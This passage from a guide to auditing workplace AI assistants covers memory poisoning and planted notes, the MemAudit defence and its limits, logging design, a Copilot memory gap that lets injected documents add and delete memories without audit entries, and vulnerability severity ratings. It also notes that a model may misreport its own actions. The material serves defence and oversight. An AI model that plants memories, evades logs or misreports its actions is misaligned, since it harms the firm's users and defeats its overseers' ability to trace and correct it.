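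Confirmation is weaker, because the manager knows that the finance director approved a discount and might well accept the note without noticing that it omits "one order". Showing the source sentence next to the proposed note would help, as would saving fewer notes. Confirmation also doesn't cover entries that the harness writes automatically, such as task records and compaction summaries.

Separate memories limit how far a bad note can spread. If all staff shared one memory, a customer's email to one account manager could affect everyone's answers. Some sharing is useful, but a note from a team chat needs the same limits on its audience as a retrieved document.

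None of these tests would reveal drift in existing notes. To find it, the auditor could take a random sample of 50 notes and have someone who knows the business compare each with its source, looking particularly for missing amounts, dates and conditions. If two of the 50 omit a limit given in the source, the firm should check every note that mentions money or access.

### Cleaning up the discount note

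In August, a finance clerk finds another quote with the 10% discount, although the manager corrected the note in July. The firm first stops the assistant from saving or using memories for that manager and keeps a copy of the memory store as evidence. Then it has to find the entries that caused the discount.

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, automate this search. Their tool replays the harmful request with one entry removed at a time and scores each entry by

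influence(m) = h(original answer) − h(answer without m)

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. It also scores how far each entry contradicts others on similar subjects. It scales both scores, combines them with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and removes the highest-ranked entries.

The audit was tested against attackers who plant memory entries through ordinary conversations with the agent. With GPT-4o, it reduced the attack success rate from 70% to 0% in a question-answering task and from 83.3% to 0% in a shopping task. Removing the same number of entries at random had almost no effect. For DeepSeek, the paper gives the success rate after the audit as both 10% and 0% for the same task and share of planted entries.

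The perfect scores also depend on the weights. With a weight of 0.4 or 0.8 on influence instead of 0.6, 19% to 40% of attacks still succeeded. A firm wouldn't know in advance which weight suited its memory store.

The method failed once about a quarter of the entries were bad. In the shopping task, when attackers had planted 24% of the entries, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 86.7% of the time after the audit. Bad entries can reinforce one another, so that removing any single one changes nothing. Tan and colleagues suggest restoring an earlier copy of the store in such cases. They acknowledge that their method requires someone to notice the harm first, that it may rank the wrong entries if the system doesn't log which memories it retrieved, and that they tested only one type of attack.

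The firm could run into the same problem with just two entries. If it removes the March note, the June task record still says the assistant quoted 10%, and if it removes only the June record, the note remains. Either replay would produce the discount again and give both entries an influence of zero. When the firm removes both, the discount disappears. The rest of the clean-up might go as follows:

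1. The firm follows the provenance records to anything that later drew on either entry, such as the August task record, summaries in saved conversations and the nightly summary in the customer's record, and corrects or removes it.
2. Finance enters the true terms in the customer database, and the firm stops accepting discounts from notes. The March emails are still in the mailbox, so the assistant could otherwise write the same note again the next time it summarises the thread.
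3. The manager reviews the quotes from June and August. The customer may already have accepted one, and the firm then has to decide whether to honour the price.
4. The auditor asks for a quote in a new session, in a resumed old conversation and with different wording, and checks that the discount doesn't return.
5. The auditor also asks for a quote for a customer with a valid discount, to check that the repair didn't block that one too.

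Restoring the store to its state before the March note would have been quicker, but it would have erased five months of useful notes. Accepting that loss would be reasonable if an attacker had planted dozens of entries. For one mistaken discount, the firm can remove the affected entries and restore the manager's access to the rest.

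## Logs, severity ratings and repeat audits

The firm could trace the discount note only because the harness had recorded where each memory entry came from. Most investigations need more than that. Suppose a customer complains in October that a reply from the firm contained another customer's order details. The account manager remembers asking for a draft and approving it, but nothing else. An investigator would need these entries:

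| Log field | Example | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | The account manager, from her login session, at 14:02 | Who asked |
| Credential | The number of a five-minute token for sending mail | Whose authority the mail server accepted |
| Sources read | Three emails, two customer records and one saved note | Where the second customer's details came from |
| Tool call | Send mail, with the recipient, text and attachment | What the assistant tried to do |
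| Policy decision | Version 12 of the recipient rule allowed it, and the manager approved it at 14:05 | Whether a control was missing or let the message through |
| Result | The mail server accepted the message | Whether the data left |
| Memory change | One new note about the customer | Whether the mistake could happen again |
| Versions | Model, standing instructions, tools, connector and rules | Whether the auditor can reproduce it on the test copy |

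The log has to list sources, because without them the investigator can't tell a planted instruction from a careless search. Ordinary code has to write the entries, because the model may misreport what it did. The entries also need a shared request number to link them. The log should include blocked calls too, since they may be the only sign of a failed attack.

Many agents' logs lack information that auditors need. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that ran existing agent logs through an automatic monitor. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. The monitor's general rules also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

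### The privacy cost

A log that kept everything in full would duplicate the mailbox and the customer database. It would also contain the payroll figures that the assistant gave the HR manager, so anyone who could read the log could bypass the access filters.

The harness can record a token's number instead of the token. For documents, it can store a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the content. But a plain hash gives little protection to values that are easy to guess. If a salary is between £20,000 and £200,000, someone can hash all 180,001 whole-pound amounts in a moment and look for a match. For identifiers, Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes, which nobody can compute without a secret key. For text that a reviewer has to read, they suggest an encrypted or restricted store.

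A hash can confirm that a document is the one the assistant read, but it can't recover the text of a deleted email. Shah and Kathrotia therefore want the firm to keep any conversation that fed a memory for as long as the memory exists. That could be years, and it may conflict with a customer's request to delete their data. The Frontier Model Forum lists monitoring agents without compromising users' privacy as an open research problem. The firm might reasonably compromise by keeping the short records for a year and most full text for 90 days, and logging who reads either.

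### Copilot's missing memory entries

Administrators search Microsoft 365 audit logs in Microsoft Purview. For an ordinary Copilot exchange, Microsoft records the user, the time, the host application, the files and emails Copilot opened, and details of any policy that restricted access. The record can also include the model's name and version, and a flag on any source in which Microsoft detected an injection attempt.

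The text of the prompt and answer is stored elsewhere. Investigators retrieve it through eDiscovery, a search tool for legal and compliance work, according to a Microsoft employee's post, *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026). Keeping the text separate from the record of the exchange seems sensible, since many people who need to know that an exchange happened don't need to read it.

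The audit log doesn't cover Copilot's memory. Microsoft's FAQ states that "Memory and personalization actions don't generate audit log entries in Purview." Rehberger pointed this out on Embrace The Red, citing the documentation as of 13 April 2026, and the sentence was still there on 14 May. Administrators can search current memories, except for the custom instructions users write for themselves, but the log doesn't record when a memory appeared or what Copilot deleted. Rehberger had shown that a document could make Copilot add and delete memories, so an attacker might have planted a memory and later removed it without creating an audit entry.

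This has changed only partly, if at all. In a roadmap entry of 21 August, Microsoft (2026) described a feature, planned for release in September, that would preserve old versions of memory items for investigations. This would be an improvement, since in May neither retention policies nor legal holds applied to memories. However, the roadmap listed the feature as still in development. Preserved versions also aren't audit entries, so they might show what a note said but not which document led Copilot to write it. Microsoft doesn't appear to have announced audit entries for memory.

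Privacy is a weak reason for the omission, because administrators can already read the memories themselves. A log entry with only the time, type of change and source would reveal less.

Until such entries exist, a customer can turn memory off, or export the memories regularly and compare the copies. Weekly exports would miss a memory that was added and deleted between two exports. After a suspected incident, the investigator should export the details that Copilot inferred from chats before turning memory off, because turning it off schedules them for deletion in 30 days. Saved memories remain stored, so a planted one could take effect again when someone turns the feature back on.

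### Recording state transfers

Even a complete list of tool calls can omit the cause of a failure. If compaction dropped the manager's instruction to "use only this customer's orders", the harmful email may come an hour later. Shah and Kathrotia, who work at Google, proposed a remedy in November 2026. The harness would write a record each time it moves content between the context, the saved transcript, persistent memory and outside systems. They call these movements state transfers and distinguish eight:

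| Transfer | In the firm's assistant | What the harness records |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A search returns an email | Its source, hash, and trust and sensitivity labels |
| Context assembly | The harness loads notes and tool descriptions | Their hashes, and which notes it admitted |
| Compaction | A summary replaces earlier conversation | Which identifiers and user restrictions survived |
| Memory write | The assistant saves a note | The note's sources, labels and writer |
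| Consolidation | The memory system merges several notes | The originals, and any entry it replaced or revoked |
| Action | The assistant sends an email | The arguments, the approval and how often the assistant has used that approval |
| Rollback | The harness undoes failed work | What it restored, and which effects it couldn't undo |
| Delegation | The assistant gives another agent a task | The data and permissions it handed over |

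Each record contains a hash of the previous one, so anyone who alters or removes an earlier record breaks the chain. A person who can rewrite the entire log could rebuild the chain, and the proposal doesn't cover that case. The firm could guard against it by regularly copying the latest hash to a system that the log's administrators can't change.

Rollbacks need to be logged because the server that runs the model may keep the model's working data for text that the harness has removed. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which this leftover data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. Firms that rent a model often can't inspect the data, so their harness can only record that it was hidden.

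Shah and Kathrotia tested the design on 240 multi-step runs. Half were sound, and the other half contained a deliberate fault. The faults included planted instructions with forged source labels, restrictions lost in summaries, approvals used again after a rollback, and helper agents with excessive permissions. Converted from percentages to runs, the results were:

| What the log recorded | Faulty runs detected, of 120 | False alarms, of 120 sound runs | Faulty step correctly identified |
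|---|---|---|---|
| Standard traces of the agent's steps | 28 | 42 | 13 |
| Tool calls only | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| State transfers, checked by ordinary code | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| State transfers, with the full set of checks | 118 | 0 | 118 |

The ten faults that ordinary code missed were restrictions lost through paraphrasing, which only a model could check for.

The comparison favors the design, because the same two people chose the faults and the fields, and the other logs lacked fields needed to detect most of the faults. The runs were also controlled tests rather than live work. The design raised no false alarms in 120 runs, but the true rate could still be about 2.5%, or 25 false alarms a day at a firm with 1,000 daily requests. The more useful result is that removing the links from each piece of content to its sources reduced the number of runs in which the design identified the faulty step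 from 118 to 58.

Storage and processing time are not much of an obstacle. A record averaged 524 bytes, and the median time for the ordinary checks was under a tenth of a millisecond per transfer. The checks that need a model take more computation, and nobody has measured how well they work on real failures. Shah and Kathrotia advise starting with actions and approvals, then adding source labels. With those two steps, the firm could probably answer most questions about the October email.

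### What a severity score leaves out

Published severity ratings are a poor guide to how urgently one customer should act. Microsoft labelled SearchLeak, the one-click Copilot leak, "critical", but the numerical scores were lower. Microsoft gave it 6.5 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw* (2026).

Both numbers use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and they differ on a single question. Microsoft answered that the attack requires the user to do something. The change history in *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) shows that the database's analysis of 8 June answered that it doesn't. For a flaw like this one, CVSS adds two parts:

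Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × u

Here u is 0.62 if the user has to act and 0.85 otherwise. The totals are 6.43 and 7.48, which CVSS rounds up to 6.5 and 7.5. Microsoft's score of 6.5 looks right, because the victim had to click a link. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that the database also gave 6.5, perhaps because the database's record includes Microsoft's score as well as its own.

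The "critical" label comes from a separate Microsoft scale. STAR Labs lists the Copilot preview flaw as critical too, though its CVSS score is only 5.3. A firm that responds first to "critical" flaws would therefore prioritize a different set of flaws from a firm that responds first to CVSS scores above 7.

None of these ratings reflects whose account the attacker reached. According to The Next Web, SearchLeak exposed whatever the signed-in user could open, which is far more for a finance director than for a trainee. CVSS lets customers adjust a score for how much confidentiality matters to them. For SearchLeak, that adjustment alone can lower Microsoft's score of 6.5 to 4.7 or raise it to 8.3.

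The scores also don't reflect whether a firm uses the affected product. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24301* (2026) gives CoSnitch a score of 8.8, higher than SearchLeak's because Microsoft judged that CoSnitch could also alter data and disrupt the service. But CoSnitch affected the consumer version of Copilot. For a firm whose staff used only the enterprise version, SearchLeak was more serious.

### How long repairs take

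| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak (Salesforce) | 28 July 2025 | 8 September 2025 | 42 days |
| HTML preview in Copilot (Microsoft) | 16 October 2025 | 5 March 2026 | 140 days |
| CoSnitch (Microsoft) | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | About eight months |

The ForcedLeak dates come from Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*, and the others from the flaws' discoverers. Three cases are too few to rank the vendors, and the repairs weren't equally hard. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* explains that Salesforce left some of the work to customers, who had to keep its list of approved addresses complete. Microsoft took 27 days just to confirm that it could reproduce the preview flaw.

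Customers usually hear about a flaw only after it is fixed, when some of the evidence may be gone. Microsoft keeps Copilot audit logs for 180 days by default. If a flaw in the enterprise version took as long to fix as CoSnitch did, log entries from the first 50 to 80 days after the report would have expired by the time it was fixed. Customers can avoid this by copying the logs to their own storage.

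### When only the vendor can repair the service

Microsoft told customers that it had fully mitigated SearchLeak and that they didn't need to do anything. The repair required no action from them, but a customer who wants to know whether someone used the flaw against them can look for signs in their own logs from the period when the service was vulnerable. After ForcedLeak, Hackread passed on advice to check existing sales enquiries for unusual submissions, which could reveal an attempt made before the fix.

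The firm can also limit the damage from undiscovered flaws. For SearchLeak, Varonis recommended letting Copilot index less content and watching for unusual requests to Bing's image service. After CoSnitch, it advised removing unneeded connections to other apps and checking whether the firm's monitoring would detect unusual data access by Copilot. Varonis sells such monitoring, but the advice is sound whichever product a firm uses.

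Some settings give customers less control than they would like. For example, an administrator can turn off Copilot's memory but can't restrict what kinds of information it saves. If a feature is too risky and has no suitable setting, the customer can keep its most sensitive files where the service can't access them. When renewing the contract, the customer can ask for prompt notice of flaws, exportable logs and permission to retest fixes on a test account.

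### When to audit again

An audit describes the system on the day of the test, and either the firm or a vendor may change it the next morning. These changes should trigger a new test of the affected parts:

| Change | What the auditor repeats |
|---|---|
| Model | Injection tests, and tests in which a protective service fails |
| Standing instructions | The same tests, and requests that the assistant should refuse |
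| Tool | Its effective rights, and the paths it creates with other tools |
| Connector | Its permissions, its tool descriptions and the outsiders whose text it brings in |
| Host application | Automatic web requests from images, fonts and previews |
| Allowlist | Who controls each new entry, and whether it fetches other addresses |
| Memory feature | Unapproved writes, isolation between users, deletion and logging |

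Vendors can make several of these changes without the customer doing anything. Microsoft (2025) announced that Copilot would personalise answers from chat history, with general release eventually set for mid-September 2026. Existing administrator settings would stay the same, so a firm that had left memory on would get the new behaviour by default. The same product can also have different features in different applications. Rehberger found that Copilot in Outlook had no memory feature when he last checked, so a clean memory test there would not apply to Copilot's main chat window.

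Microsoft acknowledges that changes to an agent's content and settings can affect security, and it logs these changes for agents built in Copilot Studio. But Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026) found in February that the logs of administrators' changes did not cover Microsoft's prebuilt agents, third-party agents or SharePoint agents. For those agents, the firm could compare the settings and available tools once a month, and run a short set of harmless tests even if nothing seems to have changed.

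A finding has to remain useful after such changes. Besides the path, the failed control and the steps to reproduce the problem, it should include the details that a later auditor would need. For the panel in the firm's customer system that loaded an outside font, the additional entries might be:

| Part of the finding | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | Panel, sanitiser and browser policy in use on 3 November |
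| Severity for this firm | High, because account managers open customer records there all day |
| Evidence of past use | No unexpected font requests in the network logs since 1 August, and no earlier logs |
| Temporary measure | Plain-text answers in the panel |
| Owner and deadline | The customer-system team, 17 November |
| Retest | The font marker doesn't arrive, and permitted charts still load |
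| Reopen if | The panel, its allowlist or the sanitiser changes |
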